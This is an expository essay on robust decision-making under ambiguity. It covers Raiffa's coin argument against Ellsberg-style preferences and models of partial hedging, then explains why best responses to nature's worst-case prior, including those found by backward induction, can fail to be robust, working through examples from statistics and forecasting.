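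Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" when they are not. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another holds 50 of each. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the second urn. A worst-case decision maker has the same preference, because the first urn might contain no balls of the chosen colour.

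The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin removes the reason for this preference. Bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the share of red balls is r, the probability of winning is

½r + ½(1 − r) = ½

This equals the chance of winning with the second urn, and it does not depend on r. Raiffa concluded that anyone who has a coin and can choose the colour has no reason to pay extra for the second urn. The two bets at s = 4 present the same choice if state 1 is a red ball and state 2 is a black one. By Raiffa's argument, accepting a safe 4 is a mistake when a coin toss is worth 5.

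Saito (2015), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, answers that there are two ways to evaluate the coin toss. Raiffa fixes the colour of the ball, averages over the coin, and only then looks for the worst case:

min_θ [½u(A,θ) + ½u(B,θ)] = 5

One can instead find the worst case after each result of the coin and then take the average:

½ min_θ u(A,θ) + ½ min_θ u(B,θ) = 0

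The first calculation corresponds to a game in which nature chooses before the coin falls, and the second to one in which it chooses afterwards. Saito considers both legitimate but finds the second more sensible for someone who thinks the ball's colour is settled after the toss.

Raiffa's side has a good reply when the urn is already full, because the coin cannot change what is in it. The expected payoff would be 0 only if the ball were always black after heads and always red after tails, and anyone who is sure that the coin and the ball are independent can rule that out. But a person can use the second calculation without believing in such a connection. After the coin lands heads, they hold an ordinary bet on red with unknown odds, and may dislike it as much as if there had been no coin.

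Part of the dispute concerns a convention in decision theory's standard framework, that of Anscombe and Aumann (1963), in which the unknown state is settled first and the lottery second. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, note that this order makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility under a single prior, but it rules out plausible choices by people who are averse to ambiguity. They build a theory with the order reversed.

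Raiffa's argument also works only if people can choose which colour to bet on. Saito points out that Ellsberg's comparisons between the urns fix the colour in advance, so people cannot use the coin to choose between red and black. Similarly, if bet B were not on offer, no lottery over bet A and the safe action would guarantee more than 4.

### Models in which a coin removes some of the ambiguity

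Saito's model includes both calculations. A person has a set of priors and a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far they believe that randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. They value a lottery at δ times the result of Raiffa's calculation plus 1 − δ times the result of the other. If all values of p are possible, the coin toss between the two bets is worth 5δ. At s = 4, the person therefore prefers the coin toss if δ is above 0.8 and the safe action if it is below.

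People may toss a coin in their heads, unobserved, so Saito derives δ from preferences over sets of options. If the two bets are equally good, someone with δ = 0 gains nothing from having both available instead of one, while someone with a higher δ values the extra option because it makes a useful lottery possible. The main new axiom requires a person to prefer one set to another if, for every lottery over the second, the first offers a lottery that is at least as good by both calculations.

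The model predicts how much people will pay to avoid ambiguity. Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and a person thinks the share of red balls is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the experimenter fixes the colour, the person will give up 0.2 of expected payoff to bet on the urn with known odds. If the person can choose the colour, the premium is (1 − δ) × 0.4/2, which is 0.1 at δ = ½ and zero at δ = 1. Someone with δ = 1 can therefore be averse to ambiguity and still appear neutral in an experiment that lets subjects choose the colour.

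Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain partial hedging by how the unknown probabilities arise. In their model, nature chooses a set of priors before the person moves and one prior from that set afterwards, so tossing a coin protects against nature's first choice but not its second.

For the two bets, suppose that each set is an interval of values of p with width w. After the coin falls, nature can choose the lowest p in the interval against bet A and the highest against bet B, so the coin toss is worth 5(1 − w). If each interval is a single point, nature has nothing left to choose and the toss is worth 5, as Raiffa argued. If the only interval runs from 0 to 1, the toss is worth 0. When the safe action pays s = 4, the coin toss beats it only if w is below 0.2.

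In Saito's model, δ describes the person, so two people who face the same urn can reasonably have different values of δ. Ke and Zhang instead ask which part of the uncertainty is already settled when the person acts. Their approach suits a case such as a new medicine whose effects in the body are fixed but whose supply depends on later events. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) also bases a model on attitudes to randomisation and its timing. In that model, people choose their set of priors at a cost.

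### How people treat the coin

An experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler found that people who dislike ambiguity do not generally like to decide by coin toss. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, reports that of their 35 ambiguity-averse subjects, 6 preferred to randomise before the state was settled, 17 were indifferent and 12 preferred not to. Raiffa's argument implies that all 35 should have wanted to randomise. But a field experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that people liked to randomise.

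To save money and keep choices separate, experimenters in these studies often pay subjects for only one randomly selected decision, but that selection can itself act as Raiffa's coin. Subjects who treat their choices as a single combined problem may therefore already be hedging, so the experiments can miss some ambiguity aversion. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) estimate that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices in this way, while the other half considered each choice in isolation.

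Some subjects may also misunderstand the task. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found evidence of this in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, but further explanation moved choices towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models. This counts against the view that ambiguity aversion is merely a mistake. It does not settle whether tossing a coin removes ambiguity, since some models of ambiguity aversion also recommend tossing one.

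Someone who accepts Raiffa's calculation still has to act on the result of the coin toss. Suppose the coin selects bet A at s = 4. The bet's worst case is 0 and the safe action still pays 4, so a decision maker who applies the worst-case criterion again will abandon the bet. Saito cites a result by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, in *Randomization and Dynamic Consistency*, that a dynamically consistent person has no preference for randomising. Delage and colleagues suggest making the commitment binding by letting a third party carry out the lottery's result, signing a contract with a penalty for deviating, or announcing the plan publicly. They accept that some people will instead reject any criterion that creates this problem.

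## What does the worst-case parameter reveal about the robust action?

With a single decision and no duality gap, we can find the robust action by solving nature's problem and taking a best response to the solution, provided there is only one best response. This is useful when nature's problem is easier to solve than the decision maker's. If several actions tie as best responses, some of them may have a very bad worst case.

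Let P* be a solution of nature's problem (the letter is P because it is often a probability distribution). If there is no gap, the robust actions are exactly the actions a that meet two conditions:

- Best response: no other action pays more than a at P*.
- Worst case: no other parameter makes a pay less than it does at P*.

Every robust action forms an equilibrium with every solution of nature's problem, so it meets both conditions. Conversely, an action that meets both conditions forms an equilibrium with P*, and the action in any equilibrium is robust.

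### Ties in the two bets

When s = 4 and the decision maker may toss a coin, nature's solution is p = 1/2. The table compares what some actions earn at p = 1/2 with what they guarantee.

| Action | Payoff at p = 1/2 | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.7, B with 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A or B with equal probability | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
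| Bet B | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best-response condition rules out the safe action and every lottery that includes it. It leaves both bets and every lottery over them, with guaranteed payoffs that range from 0 to 5 depending on the choice. A decision maker who relied on this condition alone and took bet A would be worse protected than one who ignored nature's problem and took the safe 4. The same failure can occur in problems with several stages.

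The worst-case condition determines which lottery to use. A lottery that selects bet A with probability q pays 10q in state 1 and 10(1 − q) in state 2. If q is above 1/2, the lottery pays less in state 2, so nature would gain by making that state more likely. The same holds for state 1 if q is below 1/2. So p = 1/2 is a worst case only if 10q = 10(1 − q), which gives q = 1/2.

The same reasoning works in larger problems. If P* gives positive probability to several parameters, a robust action must have the same payoff at all of them and at least that payoff at every other parameter. Otherwise nature could lower the expected payoff by moving probability to the parameters where the action does worst. A decision maker who believed P* would be indifferent among the tied lotteries, but the robust lottery also makes nature indifferent among the parameters to which P* gives positive probability.

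The best-response condition can rule out more actions at one solution of nature's problem than at another. At s = 6, every p from 0.4 to 0.6 is a solution. At p = 0.5, the safe action is the only best response, so it must be robust. At p = 0.4, bet B ties with the safe action at 6, so the condition doesn't rule it out, even though it guarantees nothing.

When there is a duality gap, the robust action may not be a best response to P*. For example, if the decision maker cannot randomize and s = 4, nature's solution is still p = 1/2 and the best responses to it are still the two bets, but the robust action is the safe one.

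*Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) gives a more extreme example. Each player names a number from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and whoever names the smaller number wins 1 from the other. Nature can respond to any lottery the decision maker uses with a number that is almost certain to be smaller, so the robust value is −1. The decision maker can do the same against any prior, so nature's value is 1. Every prior therefore solves nature's problem, and finding one gives no guidance on what to do.

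### Maximum entropy and equalisers

In forecasting, nature's solution does identify the robust action. Physicists and statisticians often have to pick a distribution when they know only a few averages. Under the maximum entropy principle, they pick the one with the highest entropy among those that fit the averages. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that this distribution is nature's solution when the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. They credit the result to Topsøe (1979) and extend it to other payoffs.

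Suppose a forecaster must give probabilities for 0, 1 or 2 machine failures tomorrow, and she knows only that the mean number is 4/7. Consider the forecast p* = (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). Each further failure halves the probability, so with logarithms to base 2 her score after x failures is

log₂ p*(x) = log₂(4/7) − x

The argument that p* is both robust and nature's solution has four steps.

1. Her expected score depends only on the mean number of failures, which is 4/7 under every distribution nature may choose. It is always log₂(4/7) − 4/7, or about −1.38. The forecast is therefore an equaliser, an action with the same expected payoff for every parameter nature may choose.
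2. If p* is the true distribution, p* is also the best forecast, because under the log score an honest forecast beats every other one.
3. Any other forecast earns less than −1.38 when p* is true, so no other forecast can guarantee as much. This makes p* the robust forecast.
4. Whatever distribution nature chooses, a forecaster who knew it could still announce p* and earn −1.38, and might do better. So nature cannot push the best attainable score below −1.38, and choosing p* holds it to exactly that. The best attainable score is minus the entropy, so p* has the highest entropy of all distributions with this mean.

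For example, if 0 failures had probability 5/7 and 2 failures had probability 2/7, the mean would still be 4/7, but a forecaster who knew these probabilities could score about −0.86. The same argument works whenever the constraints fix the averages of some quantities and log p* is a linear function of those quantities.

p* is robust because it is an equaliser and also a best response to a distribution nature may choose. A constant payoff alone is not enough. A forecast of 1/3 for each outcome always scores about −1.58, while p* scores about −1.38 under every distribution with mean 4/7. The safe action at s = 4 also has a constant payoff, but it is not robust once a coin is available.

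A robust action also need not be an equaliser. When the probability of rain lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the robust forecast of 0.6 has a higher expected score when rain is more likely. Grünwald and Dawid point out that if nature may choose any distribution over a continuous range of outcomes, the robust action typically does worst at a few isolated outcomes. P* then puts all its probability on those outcomes.

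Under the log score, the only best response to P* is to announce P* itself. If the game has an equilibrium, the robust forecast must be a best response to P*, so it must be P*. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, has the same property. For a coin of unknown bias, nature's solution and the robust forecast are both 1/2.

Now suppose the forecaster has to guess heads or tails and earns 1 for a correct guess. (Statisticians call this zero-one loss, because a wrong guess counts as a loss of 1.) Nature's solution is again 1/2, but both guesses, and any lottery over them, are best responses to it. Only the even lottery is robust. Grünwald and Dawid conclude that P* is "of no help whatsoever" here. This is the game of the two bets without the safe action and with payoffs divided by 10.

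Zero-one loss does not always produce a tie. If the probability of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.9, nature chooses 0.6. Guessing heads is then the only best response, and it is robust.

### When every best response is robust

*A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) gives two theorems that separate these cases. In the paper, a program predicts a label Y from features X, such as a genetic trait from a person's DNA. Nature picks the joint distribution of X and Y from a set built around the data, and P* is the distribution in that set that makes Y hardest to predict from X.

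Their weak theorem states that some best response to P* is robust. It requires finitely many features and labels, a bounded loss, a convex and closed set of distributions, and a closed set of attainable losses. Their strong theorem states that every best response to P* is robust, but requires best responses to vary continuously with the distribution. This condition fails under zero-one loss because the best guess switches from tails to heads as the probability of heads passes 1/2.

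A short argument shows why continuity matters. Let v be the value of nature's problem. Suppose nature moves a small step ε from P* towards some other distribution P, and let a_ε be a best response to the new mixture. Because P* holds the best attainable payoff down as far as possible, the best payoff at the mixture is at least v:

(1 − ε)u(a_ε,P*) + εu(a_ε,P) ≥ v

No action earns more than v at P*, so a_ε must earn at least v at P. If best responses and their payoffs vary continuously, then as ε shrinks, a_ε approaches the best response to P*, which therefore also earns at least v at P. Since P could be any distribution in the set, the best response to P* guarantees v.

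For the two bets, the argument fails at its last step because neither bet earns at least 5 on both sides of p = 1/2. Any step from p = 1/2 towards state 1, however small, makes bet A the best response, and bet A earns at least 5 whenever p is above 1/2 but not when it is below. A step towards state 2 makes bet B the best response, and bet B earns at least 5 whenever p is below 1/2 but not when it is above.

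A graph of nature's objective also shows the problem. The best attainable payoff is the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p), so the graph is a V with its corner at p = 1/2. Grünwald and Dawid prove that P* and a best response to it form an equilibrium if this function is differentiable at P* along suitable lines through it. At s = 6, the safe action replaces the bottom of the V with a flat segment around p = 1/2, and the best response there is robust.

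The two theorems lead to different kinds of prediction rule. With squared error and a set of distributions that match the data's feature distribution and a few of its averages, Farnia and Tse obtain ordinary least-squares regression. With zero-one loss, they obtain a classifier they call the maximum entropy machine, which chooses labels at random with probabilities that depend on the features.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

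A forecaster is fully calibrated if, when it gives an event probability v, the event happens a fraction v of the time. Full calibration is very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. In a more recent application, *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) ask how to act when the forecaster satisfies only a weaker guarantee.

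In their game, the decision maker chooses an action for each forecast v, and nature chooses q(v), the true frequency of the event after that forecast. Nature may choose any q consistent with the forecasts' guarantee. They prove that an equilibrium exists and describe the robust policy as a best response to nature's equilibrium choice, q*. For instance, if the guarantee is only that the forecasts are right on average within certain bins, q* in each bin is the average forecast there, and the decision maker should respond to that average and ignore the individual forecasts.

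Their proof of the general theorem shows that the policy is a best response to q*, but it doesn't show how to choose between actions that tie. For example, take the two bets at s = 4, and let v be a forecast of the probability of state 1. Suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only guarantee is that state 1 occurs half the time overall. Then q* is 1/2 after every forecast, so both bets are always best responses.

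One best response to q* is to take bet A when the forecast is above 1/2 and bet B otherwise. Nature can reduce this policy's payoff to 0 by choosing state 2 after every high forecast and state 1 after every low one, with state 1 still occurring half the time. Taking bet A after every forecast earns 5 whatever nature does, because its payoff depends only on how often state 1 occurs overall.

A slightly stronger guarantee, "decision calibration", makes it safe to follow the forecasts. It requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of forecasts that leads to the same action. In the example, forecasts above 1/2 average 0.75, so state 1 must occur on 75% of those occasions and bet A earns 7.5. Likewise, bet B earns 7.5 after the low forecasts. Following the forecasts is now an equaliser and a best response to the possibility that every forecast is exactly right. Kiyani and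 colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that acting on decision-calibrated forecasts as if they were correct is robust.

They also tested a robust policy on bicycle rental data, where the decision maker sets capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times a standard level. On ordinary test data, the robust policy earned an average of 0.463, against 0.474 for a policy that assumes the forecasts are correct. In each policy's own worst case, the robust policy earned 0.410 and the other policy 0.393.

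### Estimating a probability

The best-known statistical example is estimating a success probability θ from X successes in n independent trials. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, works through it in terms of losses, so the payoff here is minus the expected squared error. The method is to guess a family of priors for nature, find the statistician's best response to each, and look for a response whose expected error does not depend on θ.

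A convenient family is the Beta(a,b) priors, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). Under squared error, the unique best response is the posterior mean, the average value of θ given the data:

(X + a)/(n + a + b)

The expected squared error of this estimator is its variance plus its squared bias:

[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²]/(n + a + b)²

Multiplying out the numerator gives

a² + [n − 2a(a + b)]θ + [(a + b)² − n]θ²

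The error is constant if both square brackets are zero. This requires a + b = √n and a = √n/2, so the prior is Beta(√n/2, √n/2) and the estimator is

(X + √n/2)/(n + √n)

with an expected squared error of 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every θ. The estimator is a best response to the prior. The prior is also a worst case for the estimator, because every prior gives the same error. The estimator is therefore robust and the prior is least favourable.

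With 100 trials, the prior is Beta(5,5) and the estimator is (X + 5)/110. The usual estimator, X/100, has an expected squared error of θ(1 − θ)/100.

| θ | Error of (X + 5)/110 | Error of X/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00207 | 0.00250 |
| 0.3 | 0.00207 | 0.00210 |
| 0.2 | 0.00207 | 0.00160 |
| 0.1 | 0.00207 | 0.00090 |
| 0.02 | 0.00207 | 0.00020 |

The robust estimator lowers the largest error by about 17%, but it is better than the usual estimator only when θ is between about 0.29 and 0.71. With 10,000 trials, it lowers the largest error by only 2%, and the range where it is better narrows to between about 0.43 and 0.57.

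The trade can be much worse than this. *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin* (2012) considers tosses that are sometimes recorded wrongly, and scores estimates by an entropy-based error. The largest errors occur when θ is near 1/√N, where N is the number of tosses. The robust estimator strongly favours such values, which reduces the largest error slightly, but its error for coins with θ not close to 0 or 1 shrinks only as 1/√N instead of 1/N.

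Different priors can lead to the same robust estimator. Hoff notes that a best response depends only on the first n + 1 moments of the prior, which are the averages of θ, θ², up to θ^(n+1). With a single toss, only the averages of θ and θ² matter. The Beta(1/2,1/2) prior spreads θ from 0 to 1. A prior that allows only two equally likely coins, with heads probabilities of about 0.146 and 0.854, has the same two averages. Under either prior, the best estimate is 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails.

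Combining robust answers to separate problems may not give a robust answer to the combined problem. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the difference between two success probabilities, with 100 trials for each. Subtracting one robust estimate from the other gives the difference in successes divided by 110. If one probability is 0 and the other is 1, both estimates are pulled towards 1/2 and their biases add up, so the squared error is about 0.0083. Hoff shows that the robust estimator of the difference divides by about 107 instead, which lowers the largest squared error to about 0.0044. This estimator is not an equaliser, because its error is constant only when the two probabilities add up to 1. The error is smaller everywhere else, so nature's prior uses only such pairs.

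When no formula for the least favourable prior is available, it can be found numerically. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) does this by solving nature's problem, and then takes the posterior mean for each possible observation as the estimate. In the smallest case, the effect is 1, 0 or −1. The observation is always 1 if the effect is 1, always 0 if the effect is −1, and equally likely to be either if the effect is 0. The least favourable prior gives effects of 1, 0 and −1 probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The posterior mean is then 1/2 after observing a 1 and −1/2 after observing a 0, and the squared error is 1/4 whatever the effect. The prior determines the estimator because, under squared error, the posterior mean is the only best response to it.

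### Is the worst case a belief?

When there is no gap, someone who believed P* could choose the robust action, which some people take as a justification for it. This does show that the robust action is not strictly dominated. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, adds that if a decision rule is the only best response to some prior, no other rule does at least as well at every parameter value and better at one.

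But many other actions are optimal under some belief. At s = 4, bet A is optimal for anyone who thinks p is at least 1/2, even though it guarantees nothing. Someone who is sure p is exactly 1/2 has no reason to toss a coin instead of taking bet A. The coin toss's advantage is its guarantee of 5, which matters only to someone who isn't sure of p.

Savage objected that nature is not hostile. A human opponent has a reason to play the strategy that hurts most, so it makes sense to expect it. Nature has no such reason, and a prior is no more likely to be true because it would be bad for the decision maker. Savage had devoted several chapters of the 1954 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* to the minimax rule, including an attempt to reinterpret it as a rule for groups. In a 1971 preface to the second edition (Savage, 1972), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

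Another reason not to read P* as a belief is that it changes with the prizes and the available bets, which are not evidence about which state holds. If the prize for bet A in state 1 rises from 10 to 20, nature's solution for the bets at s = 4 moves from p = 1/2 to p = 1/3. Someone who held P* as a belief would have to think state 1 less likely because it had become more rewarding. If bet B is withdrawn instead, any p up to 0.4 becomes a solution.

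How a statistician scores an estimate also matters. In the table, a coin of unknown bias has landed heads once. The first two rows are from Hoff. The last row is about forecasting the next toss, and its robust forecast comes from *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014).

| Score | A least favourable prior | Robust answer after one head |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.75 |
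| Squared error divided by θ(1 − θ) | Beta(1,1) | 1 |
| Regret under the log score | Probability 0.3 on θ = 0, 0.4 on θ = 1/2 and 0.3 on θ = 1 | 0.8 |

Under squared error, the least favourable prior also depends on the planned number of tosses. It is Beta(5,5) for 100 tosses and Beta(50,50) for 10,000, which is much more concentrated around 1/2. A sincere opinion about a coin, formed before the first toss, would not depend on how long the experiment would last. *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin* describes a least favourable prior more generally as a property of the entire problem.

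Hansen and Sargent accept this dependence. In their example, a decision maker uses data to choose between two models and earns a reward for choosing the true one. If the rewards are equal, the worst-case prior gives each model a probability of 0.5. Halving the reward for correctly choosing model 2 lowers the probability of model 1 to 0.22, since nature now prefers model 2 to be true. They regard the worst-case prior as a device for finding a robust rule, and the decision maker need not believe it with confidence. They still think it is worth inspecting. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that people should judge subjectively whether such a prior is reasonable.

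Hansen and Sargent also let the decision maker start from a baseline prior and penalize nature for choosing a different one. The penalty is a number ξ times the relative entropy, which measures how far nature's prior is from the baseline. A very large ξ keeps nature's prior almost at the baseline, and a ξ near zero leaves nature's choice almost unrestricted.

The penalty makes it even clearer that P* may not determine the robust action. Suppose the baseline for the two bets at s = 4 is p = 0.7. If ξ is 20, nature's solution is p = 0.59 and bet A is the only best response. For any ξ below about 11.8, nature's solution is p = 1/2, but the robust lottery still changes with ξ. It selects bet A with probability 0.92 at ξ = 10, 0.71 at ξ = 5, and close to 1/2 when ξ is near zero. A decision maker who knew only that P* was 1/2 could not determine which of these lotteries was robust.

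The worst-case prior can reveal that a robust rule does not suit the problem, even when the rule's formula looks reasonable. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often a drug causes a rare side effect, and none of 100 patients has it. If X is the number of patients with the side effect, the robust estimate is (X + 5)/110, which here is 5/110, or about 4.5%. The worst-case prior behind this formula is Beta(5,5), which gives a probability of 98% to rates above 20%. A researcher who finds that absurd can restrict nature to lower rates and solve the game again.

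## Why can backward induction on nature's problem give a policy that is not robust?

In a problem with several stages, the decision maker acts more than once and may learn about the parameter along the way. The standard method for such problems is backward induction. It finds the best action at the last stage in every situation that could arise there, then moves back one stage at a time, using the values already found for the later stages. To compare actions it needs probabilities, which a robust decision maker does not have. A tempting way to get them is to solve nature's problem:

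1. Fix a transition law (a table of probabilities for moving between states) or a prior over transition laws.
2. Use backward induction to find the decision maker's best policy against it and the payoff of that policy.
3. Do the same for every other choice open to nature, and find the choice that makes this payoff smallest.
4. Adopt the policy that step 2 gave for that choice.

The first three steps solve nature's problem correctly. The mistake is in step 4, because we know only that this policy is a best response to one of nature's choices. Its worst-case value can be far below the robust value, even when there is no duality gap.

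### Two buttons, one of which works

An example from Grand-Clément shows several ways this can happen. A decision maker has two buttons. Button 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. Button 2 leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. From either state, the process returns to the buttons, so the decision maker presses one every second period, forever. Nature fixes p at 0 or 1 before the first press, so one button always leads to the good state and the other never does, but the decision maker doesn't know which is which.

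Each period of delay multiplies a payoff by a discount factor, which is 0.9 in the numbers below. The first press pays off after one period, the second after three, and so on. A decision maker who always pressed the working button would earn

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.737

The first press accounts for 0.9 of this total and all the later presses together for 3.837.

The robust policy is to toss a coin to choose the first button, keep pressing that button if it led to the good state, and switch permanently to the other if it did not. The first press reveals p, so every later press succeeds. The policy earns 0.45 + 3.837 = 4.287 whether p is 0 or 1.

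No policy guarantees more than 4.287. If the decision maker presses button 1 first with probability x, the first press earns 0.9x when p = 1 and 0.9(1 − x) when p = 0. These amounts sum to 0.9, so the smaller one is at most 0.45, and the later presses earn at most 3.837.

### Ties at the first press

Suppose that nature may choose a prior, and let μ be the probability that p = 1. Backward induction is easy here. From the second press on, the decision maker knows p, and those presses are worth 3.837 in total. The first press earns 0.9μ with button 1 and 0.9(1 − μ) with button 2. The best payoff against the prior is therefore

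3.837 + 0.9 × max(μ, 1 − μ)

It is smallest at μ = 1/2, where it equals the robust value, 4.287. So there is no gap, and the robust policy is a best response to the even prior.

But the policy that starts with button 1 for certain is also a best response. If p is 0, it wastes the first press and earns only 3.837. The same tie occurs between the two bets in a one-stage problem, and in both cases only the worst-case condition selects the even lottery.

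Backward induction is unlikely to return the lottery by chance. Grand-Clément recalls that when the transition law is known, some optimal policy never randomises. A program that picks the action with the largest value will return a single action, usually the first one listed if several tie.

### When nature has to pick a single p

If nature cannot use a prior, it must choose p = 0 or p = 1. The decision maker earns 4.737 against either, so this is the value of nature's problem, and the duality gap is 0.45.

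The policy from step 4 is now much worse. Backward induction against p = 1 gives a policy that presses button 1 every time. If p is 0, this policy never reaches the good state and earns nothing. It doesn't react to failures because it was computed for p = 1, where there are none.

Some best responses to p = 1 do react to failure, such as pressing button 1 until it fails and then switching. This policy earns 4.737 if p = 1 and 3.837 if p = 0. But no best response to p = 1 guarantees more than 3.837, because it has to start with button 1 for certain. The same holds for p = 0 and button 2, so the robust policy is not a best response to either.

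### When nature chooses p again at every visit

Another approach puts nature inside the recursion. At each visit to the buttons, one solves a small game in which the decision maker picks the probability x of pressing button 1 and nature picks p. If v is the value of being at the buttons, then

v = max_x min_p 0.9[xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)] + 0.81v

The factor is 0.81 because the next visit comes two periods later. The best x is 1/2, which gives 0.45 at each visit, so v = 0.45/0.19 = 2.368. This recursion therefore gives a policy of tossing a coin at every visit.

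Grand-Clément also analyses a different problem, in which nature may choose a new p at every visit without seeing which button the decision maker is about to press, and finds that tossing a coin every time is optimal there. There is nothing to learn in that problem, because a success with button 1 gives no information about the next p. When p is fixed, however, the same policy earns only 2.368, which is 1.919 less than the robust policy guarantees, because it goes on tossing a coin after the first press has shown which button works.

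Li and Shapiro call these two problems the static formulation and the game formulation. In the static formulation, nature's law is fixed at the start and does not respond to events. In the game formulation, nature picks a law at each stage and may use everything that has happened so far. They derive a recursion for the game formulation under very weak assumptions, but need a further condition to extend it to the static one. The two formulations have the same value for some sets of transition laws, but not for {0, 1}.

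The difference can be large even when the decision maker has nothing to decide. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between two states and pays 1 whenever it stays where it is. Nature chooses the probability λ that the next state is the first one, whatever the current state. If nature must keep the same λ for ever, the process will sometimes stay put by chance. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the first state, the total payoff is

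λ + 9[λ² + (1 − λ)²]

which is never below 4.98. If nature may change λ every period, it can alternate between 0 and 1, so that the process always moves and pays nothing.

What nature sees before it chooses also matters. If nature could pick p after seeing which button the decision maker pressed, every press would fail. The value would be 0 and every policy would be optimal, so the recursion would give no guidance.

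### Histories that nature's solution rules out

Some histories never occur under nature's solution, and a best response to that solution can do anything there without losing payoff.

Suppose there are two states, and the decision maker learns the state before acting. In state 0 the payoff is 1 whatever the decision maker does. In state 1 it is 3 after action r and 0 after action l. The robust plan is to choose r in state 1, which guarantees 1. Nature's solution is state 0, because a decision maker who plays well gets 1 there and 3 in state 1. Putting probability q on state 1 does not help nature, since it raises the best expected payoff to 1 + 2q. The decision maker's problem and nature's problem both have the value 1, so there is no gap.

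The plan that chooses l in state 1 earns 1 against state 0, as much as any other plan, so it is a best response to nature's solution. But it guarantees a payoff of only 0.

Whether backward induction makes this mistake depends on how one carries it out. If it treats the choice in state 1 as a separate problem, it compares 3 with 0 and picks r. If it weights each payoff by its probability under nature's solution, it compares 0 × 3 with 0 × 0 and finds a tie. A program that skips histories of probability zero to save time never evaluates the choice.

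Even solving every history separately does not always give a robust policy. In a version of the example with three states, the decision maker learns only whether the state is 0. If it is not, they must bet on state 1 or state 2, and the bet pays 3 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Nature's only solution is still state 0, because a decision maker who learned that the state was 1 or 2 could earn at least 1.5 on average.

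Backward induction now requires a probability for state 1 after news that has probability zero under nature's prior. Bayes' rule doesn't determine it, because the formula divides zero by zero. Someone who assumes state 1 will take the first bet, which guarantees nothing, while someone who assumes the two states are equally likely will find the bets equally good. The robust plans are those that take the first bet with probability between 1/3 and 2/3, since they earn at least 1 on average in each state.

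Grand-Clément compares this problem to the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which players also act optimally in parts of the game that they never reach. A policy that is optimal from a given starting point may act badly in states it never visits. Likewise, every law for an unvisited state is equally bad for the policy, so the worst case does not determine which law applies there.

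### A prior over p and an average p

With the two bets, it made no difference whether nature chose a state by lottery or chose a probability p directly, because the expected payoff of a single bet depends only on the overall chance of each state. The two methods are no longer equivalent once the decision maker acts repeatedly.

Suppose the decision maker presses button 1 twice. Under the even prior on p = 0 and p = 1, the first press reveals p, so the second press always has the same result and both succeed with probability 1/2. If p is instead 1/2, each press is a separate coin toss, so the first result gives no information about the second and both succeed with probability 1/4.

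The formula for the robust policy's payoff shows the same thing. After the first press, this policy has settled on button 1 with probability p and on button 2 with probability 1 − p, whichever button the coin selected. Each later press then succeeds with probability p if it has settled on button 1 and 1 − p if it has settled on button 2. Its total payoff is

0.45 + 3.837 × [p² + (1 − p)²]

This equals 4.287 at p = 0 and at p = 1, so it averages 4.287 under any prior on these two values. At p = 1/2 it is only 2.368.

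Adding p = 1/2 to the set of possible values therefore changes the problem. Every policy earns 2.368 at p = 1/2, because each button works half the time whatever has happened before. So no policy can guarantee more than 2.368, and tossing a coin at every visit guarantees exactly that amount.

| What nature may choose | Robust value | Nature's value |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1 | 4.287 | 4.737 |
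| A prior over p = 0 and p = 1 | 4.287 | 4.287 |
| p = 0, p = 1/2 or p = 1 | 2.368 | 2.368 |
| Any p from 0 to 1 | 2.368 | 2.368 |

This matters because minimax theorems usually require nature's set to be convex, and there are two ways to make it convex. Letting nature use priors closes the gap by lowering only nature's value. Filling in the values between 0 and 1 also closes the gap, but it lowers the robust value by almost half. Filling in these values is justified only if the decision maker thinks the buttons might really work at random. If the uncertainty is about which of two reliable buttons is connected, p = 1/2 cannot happen.

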